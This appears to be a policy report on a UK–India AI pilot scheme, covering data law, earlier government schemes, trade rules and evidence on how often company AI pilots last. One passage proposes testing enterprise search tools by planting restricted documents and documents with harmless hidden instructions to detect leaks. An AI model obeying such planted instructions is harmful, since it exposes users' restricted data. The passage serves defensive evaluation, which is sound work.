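The UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company established in Britain wherever it processes data. Network Science would therefore have duties under it even if the pilot involved only Indian employees, unless it kept away from the personal data, for example by letting HCLTech run the software. Sending a British client's customer data to India requires further safeguards, usually standard contract terms and a risk assessment, because India is not on Britain's list of approved destinations. Giving an engineer in Noida access to a database in London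 counts as sending the data.

Using several models complicates this because more developers and cloud companies receive the data. The router therefore has to check which of them may receive each record. A client's contract may be stricter than the law and forbid HCLTech from giving the client's data to any new supplier.

The logs need protection too, because they would show which employees had searched for maternity pay, notice periods or the grievance procedure. The Indian rules will require companies to keep certain logs for at least a year, so HCLTech can't simply delete them each night, but it can stop managers from reading them.

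### What the pilot could add to AI Force

HCLTech already sells a platform, AI Force, with most of the parts described in Network Science's presentation. *Unlocking enterprise efficiency and productivity through GenAI and Agentic AI-led service transformation* is a 2026 brochure for the platform.

| Part | Network Science | AI Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connectors | 24 named systems | Business systems, files, code and support tickets |
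| Retrieval | Search by meaning across documents and data | The same, with tools for designing searches for each client |
| Knowledge graph | Not listed | Included |
| Several models | A router chooses the model | Clients can switch between models |
| MCP | Not listed | Clients can connect to MCP servers or publish their own |
| Security and records | Login checks, policy enforcement and audit | Access by role, built-in safeguards and audit logs |

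Both documents are sales material and may omit features that the products have. Based on what they list, automatic routing is the only feature in the table that Network Science offers and AI Force might lack.

AI Force has also been used much more. HCLTech's *Engineering the Future with AI* reports that a newer version is running in more than 75 client accounts. It also describes LUMI, an AI platform that answers HCLTech employees' questions. An enterprise brain would therefore overlap with LUMI if it were for HCLTech's staff, and with AI Force if it were for clients.

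HCLTech also has more than one source of models. Besides its Anthropic unit, it reports a partnership with OpenAI that dates from July 2025. In July 2026 HCLTech announced that its system for managing AI, including AI Force, had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. The certification covers how the company manages AI and does not guarantee that a particular answer is right.

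Network Science might still be useful to HCLTech. AI Force is aimed mainly at software development, IT operations and business processes, whereas Network Science offers every employee a single search bar. Network Science might also be cheaper or quicker to install, which would help HCLTech sell to the mid-sized companies that Network Science already aims to serve. Its portfolio of start-ups could also supply specialised agents that HCLTech hasn't built.

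Speed of installation would be easy to test. HCLTech could choose ten systems and give Network Science and an AI Force team four weeks each to connect them, counting only the connectors that return the right documents to the right people. If AI Force connected nine and Network Science six, then even with a good search bar, HCLTech would have little reason to continue with Network Science.

HCLTech could then ask both platforms the same 400 questions, using two test accounts with different permissions. Some questions should have no answer in the records, and others an outdated answer that is easier to find than the current one. Testers could also plant marked documents that only one account may see, and some that contain harmless hidden instructions. Any sign of a restricted document in the wrong account's answers would count as a leak.

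If no leak appeared on either account in 400 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, by the same calculation as for CRED's agents. At that rate, 223,000 employees each asking one question a day would trigger nearly 1,700 leaks daily. HCLTech would have to run far more questions automatically and inspect the code that enforces permissions before giving the software access to 100 systems.

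## The 2018 Healthcare AI Catalyst and later government schemes

In 2018 the British government launched a scheme similar to the accelerator, the UK–India Healthcare AI Catalyst, which offered British AI companies grants to test their products with Indian healthcare providers. The government published the size of the Catalyst's grants but has not said whether the accelerator provides any funding.

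Wired-Gov's notice *The UK-India Healthcare AI Catalyst (HAIC) competition* (2018) announced funding of £25,000 to £80,000 each for three to five companies. Each company would set up and run a six-to-nine-month pilot to test whether its product could work in Indian healthcare. The then Department for International Trade would pay up to 70% of a small company's costs, 50% of a medium-sized company's and 25% of a large one's.

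A small company that received the full £80,000 could therefore run a project costing about £114,000 and pay £34,000 of it. Suppose it expected to earn £200,000 from an Indian contract if the pilot succeeded. It would need at least a 57% chance of winning that contract to break even without the grant, but only 17% with it. A company whose chances fell between those figures would go ahead only because of the grant, so its pilot would be additional. A company with a 70% chance would have gone ahead anyway, and the grant would just have saved it £80,000.

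### What happened to the Catalyst

The Catalyst was part of a wider technology partnership that prime ministers Theresa May and Narendra Modi agreed in April 2018. The UK government's *UK and India agree ambitious new tech partnership* promised £1 million to try out the partnership and potentially up to £13 million more by 2022. The government based its hopes partly on a similar hub in Israel, which it credited with £62 million of deals over five years. Some of those deals would presumably have happened anyway, so the figure probably overstates what the hub added.

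Officials launched the Catalyst in December 2018 at a technology festival in New Delhi, with a budget of £1 million. The UK India Business Council's blog post *The Tech Collaboration Defining India's Healthcare Horizon* reported that officials had announced the first five shortlisted companies, but it didn't name them. According to the India-UK FutureTech Festival's *Agenda* (2018), companies would start work that month in district hospitals and primary health centres, and further rounds would follow within a year.

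The shortlist was later cut to three companies and the start date pushed back. Noel Gordon, who chaired NHS Digital, wrote in an undated article for India Inc. Group, apparently in 2019, that a panel of Indian clinicians had shortlisted the three. Their products would help screen for eye disease, lung cancer, and maternal and child health conditions. The companies were due to start "over the summer" with public healthcare providers in the states of Haryana and Maharashtra. Gordon expected the scheme to generate around £50 million of business for Britain's digital health industry, or 50 times its cost.

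The last record of the Catalyst is another undated article, *AI is a key area for UK-India healthcare cooperation*, in India Global Business. Madhukar Bose, who wrote it, was responsible for India at Healthcare UK, the government body behind the scheme. He wrote that the first phase had "just started implementation", and that India would adopt the products nationwide if their effect was positive enough.

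No winners' names, results or evaluation had become public by December 2026, so it isn't known whether any pilot finished or expanded. An evaluation may still exist in a government archive. The pandemic reached India in early 2020 and could easily have stopped a hospital pilot that had started late, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

It is also unclear how the £1 million was spent. Five grants of £80,000 come to £400,000, so at least £600,000 must have been meant for something else, such as business support, administration or later rounds.

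UKIBC's post mentioned one London company, Visulytix, which made software that detected eye disease, as an example of what British technology could offer India. The Gazette's *Resolutions for Winding-up* (2019) records that its members voted to close it on 18 December 2019, 14 months after the competition notice, and Companies House's *Company Overview for VISULYTIX LIMITED (09829989)* dates its dissolution to July 2022. Nothing shows that Visulytix won a grant, so its closure is not evidence about the Catalyst's results. But it shows that a small supplier can close in less time than a public scheme takes to get from a shortlist to a hospital. Vortex IQ has raised only $1 million, so HCLTech might agree in advance what happens to the software if the company closes.

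### Why hospitals were difficult hosts

In a typical eye-screening pilot, a nurse photographs the back of a patient's eye, software checks the photo for signs of disease, and the nurse refers patients who need a specialist. Because a disease can look different in a different population, Bose expected the companies to check their systems on Indian data and perhaps retrain them, which is a lot to do in six to nine months.

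Conditions in the clinic can also cause problems. Beede, Baylor, Hersch and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied Google's eye-screening software in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as not good enough to assess, often because the room was too bright. This problem had not appeared in earlier accuracy tests because they used better photographs.

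The Catalyst also sent companies to public hospitals and rural health centres, the hosts least likely to be ready. In *Artificial intelligence for healthcare*, Munoz Parry and Aneja (2020) described the use of AI in Indian medicine as at a very early stage and expected well-established private hospitals to be the main adopters. They gave cost, digital infrastructure and the uneven capacity of states and medical staff as reasons.

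The accelerator's hosts are technology companies with engineers and digital records. If its pilots go better than the Catalyst's seem to have gone, the choice of hosts could explain most of the difference.

A more recent British health scheme requires less of those involved. Medipex's *UK innovators invited to join exclusive India market entry cohort for 2026* (2026) invited diagnostics companies to spend five days in October visiting Mumbai, Hyderabad and Delhi. Companies can make contacts on a trip like this but can't test their products.

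### The Technology Security Initiative

In July 2024 the two governments launched the Technology Security Initiative, which covers telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials. The two countries' national security advisers oversee it. When Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visited India in October 2025, the governments added plans for a Joint Centre for AI and a centre for research on telecoms networks.

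| Commitment | Public money | Known progress by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare AI Catalyst (2018) | £1 million | First phase began; no known results |
| Technology Security Initiative (July 2024) | No single published budget | Research links and new partnerships between companies |
| Joint Centre for AI (October 2025) | No known budget | Plan announced; no known results |
| Connectivity and Innovation Centre (October 2025) | £24 million at first, from both countries | Plan announced; no known results |
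| AI Impact Summit (February 2026) | Not a funding scheme | Took place in New Delhi and produced a voluntary declaration |
| Trade agreement | Not a funding scheme | In force since 15 July 2026 |

The Joint Centre is meant to work on trustworthy AI for fields such as health, climate and finance. The connectivity centre covers the use of AI in future mobile networks, satellite links and telecoms security. Both are research projects, so 14 months is too soon to expect much from them. The accelerator is much closer to the market and should produce results sooner.

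### Cooperation on AI security

Britain and India have not always agreed about AI security. India co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and signed its declaration. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. A year later, both were among more than 80 countries that endorsed the New Delhi summit's non-binding declaration.

Both countries now have public institutes that could work together. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and spread the work across universities and other organisations. Narayan named AI security as a priority during his December visit, but by 6 December no joint testing programme was known to have resulted from the visit.

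Language would be a good place to start. Safeguards that work in English may fail when someone makes the same request in a mixture of Hindi and English. In 2018, members of a British trade mission saw research in Hyderabad on understanding such sentences, according to the Industrial Strategy blog's *Inside the UK* (2018). Indian researchers could write realistic tests, and the British institute could run them on models that developers have not yet released. CRED would benefit, since its customers presumably write this way.

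### What the trade agreement changes for a small software company

Britain and India finished negotiating their trade agreement in May 2025, and it took effect on 15 July 2026. It changes fairly little for a small British company selling software online to a private Indian firm. India wasn't charging customs duty on such sales, so the tariff cuts don't help.

The agreement's digital trade rules support electronic contracts and signatures, and they generally stop either government from demanding a program's source code as a condition of letting a company sell it. Regulators can still ask for code in some cases. The restriction protects a company like Exception, whose code may be one of its most valuable assets, but only from governments. Infosys could still refuse to buy the product without seeing the code.

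The larger change is in public contracts. The British government estimates that the agreement lets UK companies compete for about 40,000 Indian government contracts a year, worth £38 billion. Products with at least 20% British content also get better treatment than most foreign products under India's rules favouring local suppliers. None of the four pilots has a public host. A company with 30 employees would struggle to bid alone for a government contract in Delhi, but it could more easily supply part of a bid by HCLTech, and a successful pilot would then be worth more than a single sale.

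The agreement does not guarantee that companies can move data freely between the two countries, so the data protection duties that affect Network Science still apply. It also does not shorten a host's security review or remove the need to write a connector. For most small suppliers, finding a customer and passing its checks probably cost more than any trade barrier the agreement removed.

### Leading in the use of AI

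Narayan's case for schemes like the accelerator is that Britain and India can lead in using AI even if companies elsewhere build the largest models. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers a respectable historical argument for this, that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use.

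Cost is another reason for the same policy. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but small companies can build products on top of one, as the four suppliers appear to do. India has millions of technology workers, and Britain has many small AI companies and potential business users.

The argument applies less well to the accelerator than to Britain's policy at home. If a tool makes HCLTech more productive, most of the gain goes to HCLTech and its clients. Britain gets the supplier's revenue, plus lower prices for any British clients, which is an ordinary argument for exports of any kind.

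A country that uses other people's models also depends on their developers. A developer can raise the price of a model, withdraw it or launch a competing product, and the company that built on the model has little recourse. Suppliers can reduce this risk by making it easy to switch models, which is part of what Network Science sells. They can't do much about a developer that enters their market, and Infosys and HCLTech already work directly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

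### Funder, buyer and matchmaker

The British government has been spending far more at home. Its 2026 schemes include a £200 million programme to spread the use of AI, which would pay for 2,500 of the Catalyst's largest grants, and a £100 million competition for British AI companies. The programme is aimed at organisations that use AI, so it is more useful to a supplier that has a good product but no customers. The competition is aimed at the suppliers themselves and is more useful to one whose customers are waiting for an unfinished product.

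State funding lowers the cost to companies of trying something, but it may pay for projects they would have carried out anyway, like that of the applicant with the 70% chance. The Catalyst limited this risk by making every company pay part of the cost, which also discouraged applicants who didn't believe in their own product.

The state can also be a customer. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended that public bodies look for promising AI products, pilot them, and then buy the successful ones on a large scale. A purchase gives a small company revenue and a well-known customer it can cite. It also tests the product more severely than a grant does, because the buyer has to use it. But a public body may be reluctant to admit that a pilot it announced has failed.

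Through the accelerator, the state matches companies with hosts, but whether it also provides funding is unknown. Matching costs little and leaves the decision to buy with the host, which knows its own needs better than any official. It is also the role that makes it easiest for the state to claim credit for a deal that was already likely to happen. That is a real possibility here because Disseqt AI and Network Science both had earlier links to the accelerator's hosts.

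### Whether small schemes are worth having

The most developed criticism of Britain and India's cooperation comes from the think tank Carnegie India. In *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative*, Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) drew on a private discussion with 60 officials, scientists, investors and others. They thought that officials were running the Initiative without enough political backing or a clear strategic purpose, and warned that it could become another science partnership like those both countries have with many others.

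They wanted the two governments to choose a few very ambitious joint projects, such as gene editing inside the body or semiconductors made from materials a few atoms thick. Britain would contribute research, and India manufacturing and a large market. Participants also asked for stable, long-term funding and a fair sharing of risk. On AI, one expert said that "making chatbots alone won't cut it" and that the countries needed to build infrastructure.

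By that standard the accelerator looks slight. But Chaudhuri and colleagues also wrote that ordinary cooperation between businesses should continue, so they objected to small schemes only as a substitute for a strategy. Their own proposals carry a different risk, because a large joint project that fails costs far more than four pilots, and they acknowledged that gene editing inside the body can't yet be done at scale. Some of the people they consulted would also stand to receive the funding.

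A more practical complaint is that governments keep starting small schemes and lose track of the old ones. The festival's organisers gave the Catalyst's launch a 20-minute slot, straight after the launch of a start-up fund to which Britain had promised up to £38 million and India £20 million. Ministers get far more attention for launching a scheme than for evaluating it three years later. Every scheme also needs its own rules, judges and publicity, and a company with ten employees has to work out which one is worth applying to.

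Defenders can reply that small pilots are a cheap way to build trust. A large company takes a risk when it gives an unknown foreign supplier access to its systems, and a government introduction may be enough to persuade it to consider one. Once the company's lawyers and security staff have approved the supplier, a second project is much easier. The pilots may also have diplomatic benefits. The Cabinet Office points out that India is one of the top foreign investors in Britain's technology sector, so goodwill at Infosys or HCLTech could be worth more to Britain than the suppliers' sales.

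Small pilots also provide information. If £400,000 of grants had shown that four out of five products didn't work in Indian hospitals, the money would have been well spent, because both governments would have avoided paying to install those products in thousands of clinics. The Thai study was useful for this reason.

I find this defence convincing in principle, but it holds only if someone publishes the results. Anyone designing a new scheme in 2026 could learn from the Catalyst's notice how to set a grant, but not which products worked, which hosts were helpful or why the start was delayed. A two-page summary of each pilot, including the failures, would have taken very little work. The same would be true of the accelerator.

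### India's support for its own AI companies

In 2024 India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of more than ₹10,000 crore (₹100 billion) that funds computing power, Indian models and start-ups to make the country less dependent on foreign technology. Rediff's *How IndiaAI Mission Is Helping AI Startups Scale Globally* (2026) reported that the mission had chosen ten Indian start-ups to help expand abroad. British suppliers may therefore face subsidised Indian competitors in both India and the UK.

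One of the mission's schemes, which resembles the Catalyst, offers grants for AI products for cancer care. *IndiaAI's Cancer Challenge Selects 10 AI Solutions for Grant Support* reports that ten of 299 proposals succeeded. Winners can also test their products in clinical settings, and the scheme is meant to help the products spread through public healthcare. The Catalyst's notice also mentioned expansion after a successful pilot but gave no sum for it. The British government has not said what follows a successful pilot under the accelerator.

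The industry wants more help of this kind, and Nasscom has requested an AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme (Hindustan Times, *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28*, 2026). If the government agrees, Infosys and HCLTech might get public support to develop products that compete with those they are now testing.

India is still open to foreign tools. Analytics India Magazine reported that Amitabh Kant, who then ran the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, said at the 2018 festival that India was keen to invite "the best technology companies and solutions". Indian IT services firms earn much of their money by installing other companies' software, so a good British product gives them more to sell.

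But India will probably want to be more than a customer. Chaudhuri and colleagues expected its commitment to the Initiative to depend on the investment and technology it receives from Britain. A supplier could respond by hiring engineers in Bengaluru or letting its Indian host develop and resell part of the product. Disseqt AI, which already has operations in India, is better placed to do this than a company with a single office in Edinburgh.

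## How often company trials of AI lead to lasting use

No results from the Healthcare AI Catalyst are public, so the best guide to the accelerator's prospects is research on company trials of AI in general. Published success rates range from 5% to over 80%, largely because "success" can mean that the tool works in the trial, that the host keeps it and pays for it, or that the host's results improve.

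Any of these can happen without the others. HCLTech might find that a billing tool works well but decline to buy it because its own engineers could build one. Or it might buy the tool but see no extra profit because clients demand lower prices. A host can also buy a tool that doesn't work if nobody measures its results. A trial that leads a host to reject a poor tool has been useful, though most surveys would count it as a failure.

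### What surveys of companies measure

The most recent large survey is *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It covered 1,719 people in 97 countries and ran in May and June. About 37% said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, a similar share to a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

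These figures measure whether an organisation's results improved from all the AI it uses. They are a poor guide to how often a single pilot succeeds, because a useful tool's effect can be too small to notice in those results. HCLTech makes roughly $2.7 billion a year in operating profit, so a tool that saved it $1 million would add less than 0.04%.

The survey's figures on use are more relevant to whether hosts keep their tools. The share of organisations expanding AI beyond pilots rose from 38% to 44% in a year. Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, such as Infosys and HCLTech, the share expanding AI agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40%. Among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%.

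Use grew but the share reporting a profit did not, perhaps because profits take longer to appear or running costs absorb some of the savings. Competition may also be forcing companies to pass savings on to customers, as seems to be happening to Infosys. The survey can't separate these explanations, since it relies on what one person in each organisation believes about its profits.

ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of individual projects were in full production, double the share in 2024. Only one in four initiatives was achieving the expected return on growth, but a project that misses its target may still be worth keeping.

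*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build AI agents. Of the 111 who gave their system's stage, 82% said it was in production or in a pilot. That figure can't show how many pilots last, because it combines pilots with systems in production. People whose projects had been cancelled were probably also less likely to answer.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the same study, 68% of working agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Exception might therefore have a better chance with an agent that does half of a bank's identity check and then stops for review. Models have improved since the study, but a cautious host may still want that arrangement.

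The research firm Gartner was more pessimistic. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027, which is still a year away.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on AI pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group linked to the MIT Media Lab. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They wrote that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI. Fortune reported this under a headline about 95% of pilots failing (Estrada, *MIT report*, 2025).

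The closest thing to a source for the number is a chart about task-specific tools. It shows that 60% of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 5% is therefore a share of all the organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was 25% (5 out of 20). For general-purpose chatbots, it was 80% (40 out of 50).

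The definition of success was also strict. A tool counted only if users or executives had described a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A company that happily paid for a modestly useful tool would have counted as a failure, an objection the trade news site BigDATAwire also raised. The 5% figure therefore reflects both continued use of a tool and better results from it.

The sample was also small. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, about ten had piloted a specialised tool and two or three had succeeded. Three successes in ten pilots are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Challapally and colleagues described the figures as only "directionally accurate".

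They also reported that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. This would be good news for the four British suppliers, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a 25% success rate for all specialised tools. The two figures add up to 100%, and a table in the report labels them as percentages of deployments, so they may show how the successful projects divided between bought and built tools rather than how often each kind succeeded.

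*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) collects some of the criticism. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, found no support for the 95% figure and wanted NANDA to publish its data or retract the report. Raynovich also pointed out that NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, which the report recommends. His own counterevidence, a database of more than 130 companies that reported benefits from AI, is weaker because a collection of successes is compatible with almost any failure rate, and he acknowledges the bias.

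McKinsey's surveys are better evidence against the claim. In 2025, the year of the NANDA report, about 37% of respondents already attributed some profit to AI, which doesn't fit with 95% of organisations getting nothing. The evidence still fits a weaker claim, that few companies get large and lasting gains. McKinsey's 6% and NANDA's 5% are close because both use strict criteria.

### Measured trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

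The British government has run more careful trials on its own staff. The Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 employees Microsoft's AI assistant for office programs from October to December 2024, and reported the results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the employees had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random. It asked all of them to keep a diary for a week and analysed 300 of the diaries.

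About 72% of those who kept diaries were satisfied with Copilot. They estimated that it saved 1.3 hours on each document they drafted. But the average user turned to it only about once per working day.

The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst scored the work without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
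| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The sample is far too small to give reliable averages, and today's models are much better. But the Excel result is a warning against measuring only satisfaction and estimated savings, because people who kept diaries believed that Copilot had saved them time on data analysis.

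The evaluation mainly measured whether the tool worked in the trial. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had not designed the study to look for any. It left value for money to a separate assessment.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 similar employees without it, adjusting for differences such as job type and enthusiasm for AI. Users saved an estimated 19 minutes a day, about 4% of a working day. An earlier trial across government, which had no comparison group, produced an estimate of 26 minutes.

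Even the 19-minute figure may be too high. The department gave licences to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated, had no measurements from before the trial, and relied on what employees reported. It also found that 77% of users were extremely interested in keeping Copilot, while 50% had been extremely interested in getting it. That is a good sign for lasting use, although the users weren't paying for Copilot themselves.

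### Why trials stall

Pilots often leave out the work that permanent use requires. The supplier can clean a few thousand records by hand, but the host's full database may contain duplicates and missing fields. A tool can run on exported spreadsheets during a trial, whereas regular use needs connectors that someone has to maintain. A trial on copied data may need only a light security check, in which case the full review starts after everyone thinks the tool has passed.

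The organisation can also lose interest. The manager who wanted the tool may move to another job, leaving nobody responsible for it. An innovation team may pay for the trial, but the department that would use the tool may have no money for it until the next financial year. If a pilot has an 80% chance of getting past each of five such obstacles, it has about a one-in-three chance of getting past all of them.

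Digital Catapult's *Applied AI Growth Programme*, a public scheme for British AI companies, offers 12 weeks of help to those that have completed a pilot but struggle with problems such as data, integration and governance. Webindia123's *HCLTech launches AI-powered nano GCC to help enterprises scale AI beyond pilots* describes a service that HCLTech introduced in October 2026 for companies struggling to move past the pilot stage. HCLTech should therefore know the difficulties well, but its own purchasing process may be no faster than other companies'.

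Employees may prefer a different tool to the one on trial. Challapally and colleagues found that unwillingness to adopt new tools was the most commonly reported barrier. They describe a lawyer who kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it, even though her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. HCLTech's staff could likewise choose not to use Network Science's search bar if they already have an assistant they like.

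Companies may also need to reorganise work around the tool, so that employees don't repeat what it has already done. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents with the largest profit gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The first group had only 92 people, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and increasing profits, but it is plausible that the redesign contributed to the gains.

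A more recent threat to suppliers is that the host may like the product but build its own version. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding agents. The share was 41% among technology companies. Infosys or HCLTech could therefore use what they learn from a successful pilot to build a similar product themselves.

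### Purchasing cycles and dependence on one customer

A small supplier can fail even if the host eventually wants its product. Challapally and colleagues reported that companies take between two and 18 months to go from inviting bids to using a tool. The best mid-sized companies moved from pilot to full use in about 90 days, while large ones needed nine months or more. These are rough figures from interviews. A supplier with £1 million in the bank that loses £80,000 a month would run out of money in just over a year, before an 18-month process finished.

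Large buyers also distrust start-ups. One told the researchers that it would rather wait for an existing partner to add AI than "gamble on a startup". Successful start-ups often overcame this distrust by selling through companies the buyer already used, including IT services firms. This is another reason Infosys and HCLTech could be worth more to a British supplier as resellers than as customers.

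A large customer can also put a supplier at risk. If a supplier with £1 million in annual sales wins a £1 million contract from HCLTech, half its income depends on one client. HCLTech can demand a lower price at renewal or ask for features that nobody else needs. If HCLTech leaves, the supplier may have to dismiss half its staff. Before starting, a supplier should ask for a paid pilot and a date by which the host will decide, and it should refuse to give the host exclusive rights.

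### Additionality and the Creative Credits experiment

Even successful pilots would not show the accelerator's additionality, which is what it achieved beyond what would have happened anyway. If three of the four pilots led to contracts, but two of those would have been signed without the accelerator, it would have added one contract.

Disseqt AI's work with Infosys and HCLTech, announced in 2025, shows that such links can form without help. CIO&Leader's *Disseqt Partners with Tata Technologies and Infosys* quotes Disseqt's chief executive, Apoorva Kumar, as saying that the company was already working with Infosys on several projects.

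When a lottery decides which companies join a scheme, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing winners with losers. In *Creative Credits*, Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues (2013) tested a scheme in the Manchester area that gave small firms £4,000 vouchers to spend on services such as web design or advertising. Each firm had to add at least £1,000 of its own and hire a creative business it had not used before. A lottery chose 150 winners from the 672 firms that made eligible applications in 2009 and 2010.

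Of the 150 winners, 144 (96%) went ahead with their projects, as did 36 (12%) of the 301 losing firms that answered the first survey. The vouchers therefore raised the share of firms that went ahead by 84 percentage points. About 18 of the winners would have gone ahead anyway, and about 126 did so because of the voucher. Each additional project cost roughly £4,800 in vouchers.

The count of additional projects includes only those within the scheme's window of four to five months. In interviews, 15 firms said the voucher had brought their project forward, so some of the additional projects would have happened later without it.

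The researchers then followed 274 of the firms for a year after the projects ended. Each figure below covers the previous six months.

| | Voucher, at 6 months | No voucher, at 6 months | Voucher, at 12 months | No voucher, at 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced a new product or service | 72.4% | 55.9% | 70.8% | 63.0% |
| Introduced a new process | 63.8% | 47.2% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
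| Average sales growth | 7.5% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |

At six months the winners were clearly more innovative, and there was weaker evidence that their sales had grown faster. At 12 months none of the differences was statistically significant. The Enterprise Research Centre (2014) therefore warned that good results after six months "may be illusory", and What Works Growth, which reviews evidence on local economic policy, concluded that the scheme had no long-term impact.

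The experiment found no good evidence of a lasting benefit, though this does not quite prove that the benefits disappeared. The gap in new products at 12 months was 7.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the true effect could have been zero or as large as it was at six months. Winners were also no more likely than losers to work with creative businesses later on. Some had treated the project as a one-off purchase, and others had communicated badly with their partner.

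*The effectiveness of public support for high-potential businesses*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a much larger trial that may give a clearer answer. It is a long-term study of a nationwide British lottery for vouchers of up to £5,000.

In the Manchester experiment, every eligible applicant could use an online gallery to find a creative partner, whether or not they won funding. Of those with only the gallery, 12% went ahead, compared with 96% of those who also received money. This is discouraging if the accelerator provides introductions but no funding. However, a minister's announcement is a much stronger introduction than a web page, and a few thousand pounds would make little difference to a company as large as Infosys.

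### Evidence on British accelerators

Business accelerators usually offer young companies a package of support, while incubators provide lighter help, according to What Works Growth's *Business advice toolkit*. BEIS, then the UK's business department, published the main British study, *The impact of business accelerators and incubators in the UK*, in 2019. Nesta, an innovation charity, reported that more than 60% of start-ups in the study thought their programme had contributed significantly to their success. Public funders were spending £20–30 million a year on such programmes.

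Founders' opinions are weak evidence of how much difference the programme made. Founders can't know how they would have done without it, and those whose companies closed are hard to survey.

Accelerators may also help by choosing well. LSE's *Supporting Entrepreneurs* summarises research by the economist Juanita González-Uribe, who found that accelerators can help investors identify the businesses most likely to succeed. The UK–India award might similarly persuade other Indian companies to take a supplier seriously. But good judges pick companies that would do well anyway, so comparing winners with ordinary companies would make the scheme look more effective than it is.

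### How little four pilots can prove

If each pilot has a 30% chance of leading to a contract, and the pilots are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

The government would therefore have a 76% chance of having at least one success to announce, even if the accelerator had not improved any supplier's prospects. HCLTech hosts two of the pilots, so those two may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance would fall to 66%.

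A single contract would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 80%. After four failures, the true rate could still be as high as 53%.

Measuring the accelerator's own effect is harder still. If it raised a supplier's chance of a contract from 20% to 30%, a good result for a cheap scheme, researchers would need about 290 suppliers in the scheme and another 290 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With four winners a year, the scheme would take more than 70 years to reach that number.

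The individual tools are much easier to test than the scheme as a whole, because each pilot can cover thousands of invoices, conversations or questions. The four pilots could therefore produce good evidence about the products they test but almost none about the scheme.

### What a sound evaluation would include

The host should start by collecting three months of figures on the cost, time and errors of its current work, which would give it the baseline that the Department for Work and Pensions lacked. A random comparison like the one described for Vortex IQ's tool would suit the other pilots too, since volunteers tend to be enthusiasts.

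The host and supplier should also agree in advance on one main measure, what result would justify buying, and who will decide. Extra measures make a false success more likely. A useless tool tested on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

The government could choose the scheme's participants by lottery from the applicants the judges consider good enough. If it prefers to keep the pitching competition, it could at least ask the runners-up a year later whether they had found an Indian customer. Either method would take many rounds to produce a firm answer, but recording the outcomes from the start would cost little.

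Follow-up should continue until the host has renewed its contract at least once. A first contract can reflect enthusiasm or a discount, while a renewal means the host has used the tool and still thinks it is worth the money. The government should make answering the surveys a condition of entry. In the Manchester experiment, 78% of the winners who answered the first survey were still responding a year after the projects ended, compared with only 52% of the losers. A gap that large could easily distort the results, though the researchers found no sign that it had.

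Companies will not want to publish a failure, so they need to agree to publish before they know the result. They could leave out client data and prices and state only what the tool was meant to achieve, what it achieved, whether the host was still paying for it a year later and, if not, why. The Department for Business and Trade published its finding that staff were slower and less accurate at spreadsheets with Copilot. Narayan is now a minister in that department's successor and in one other department.
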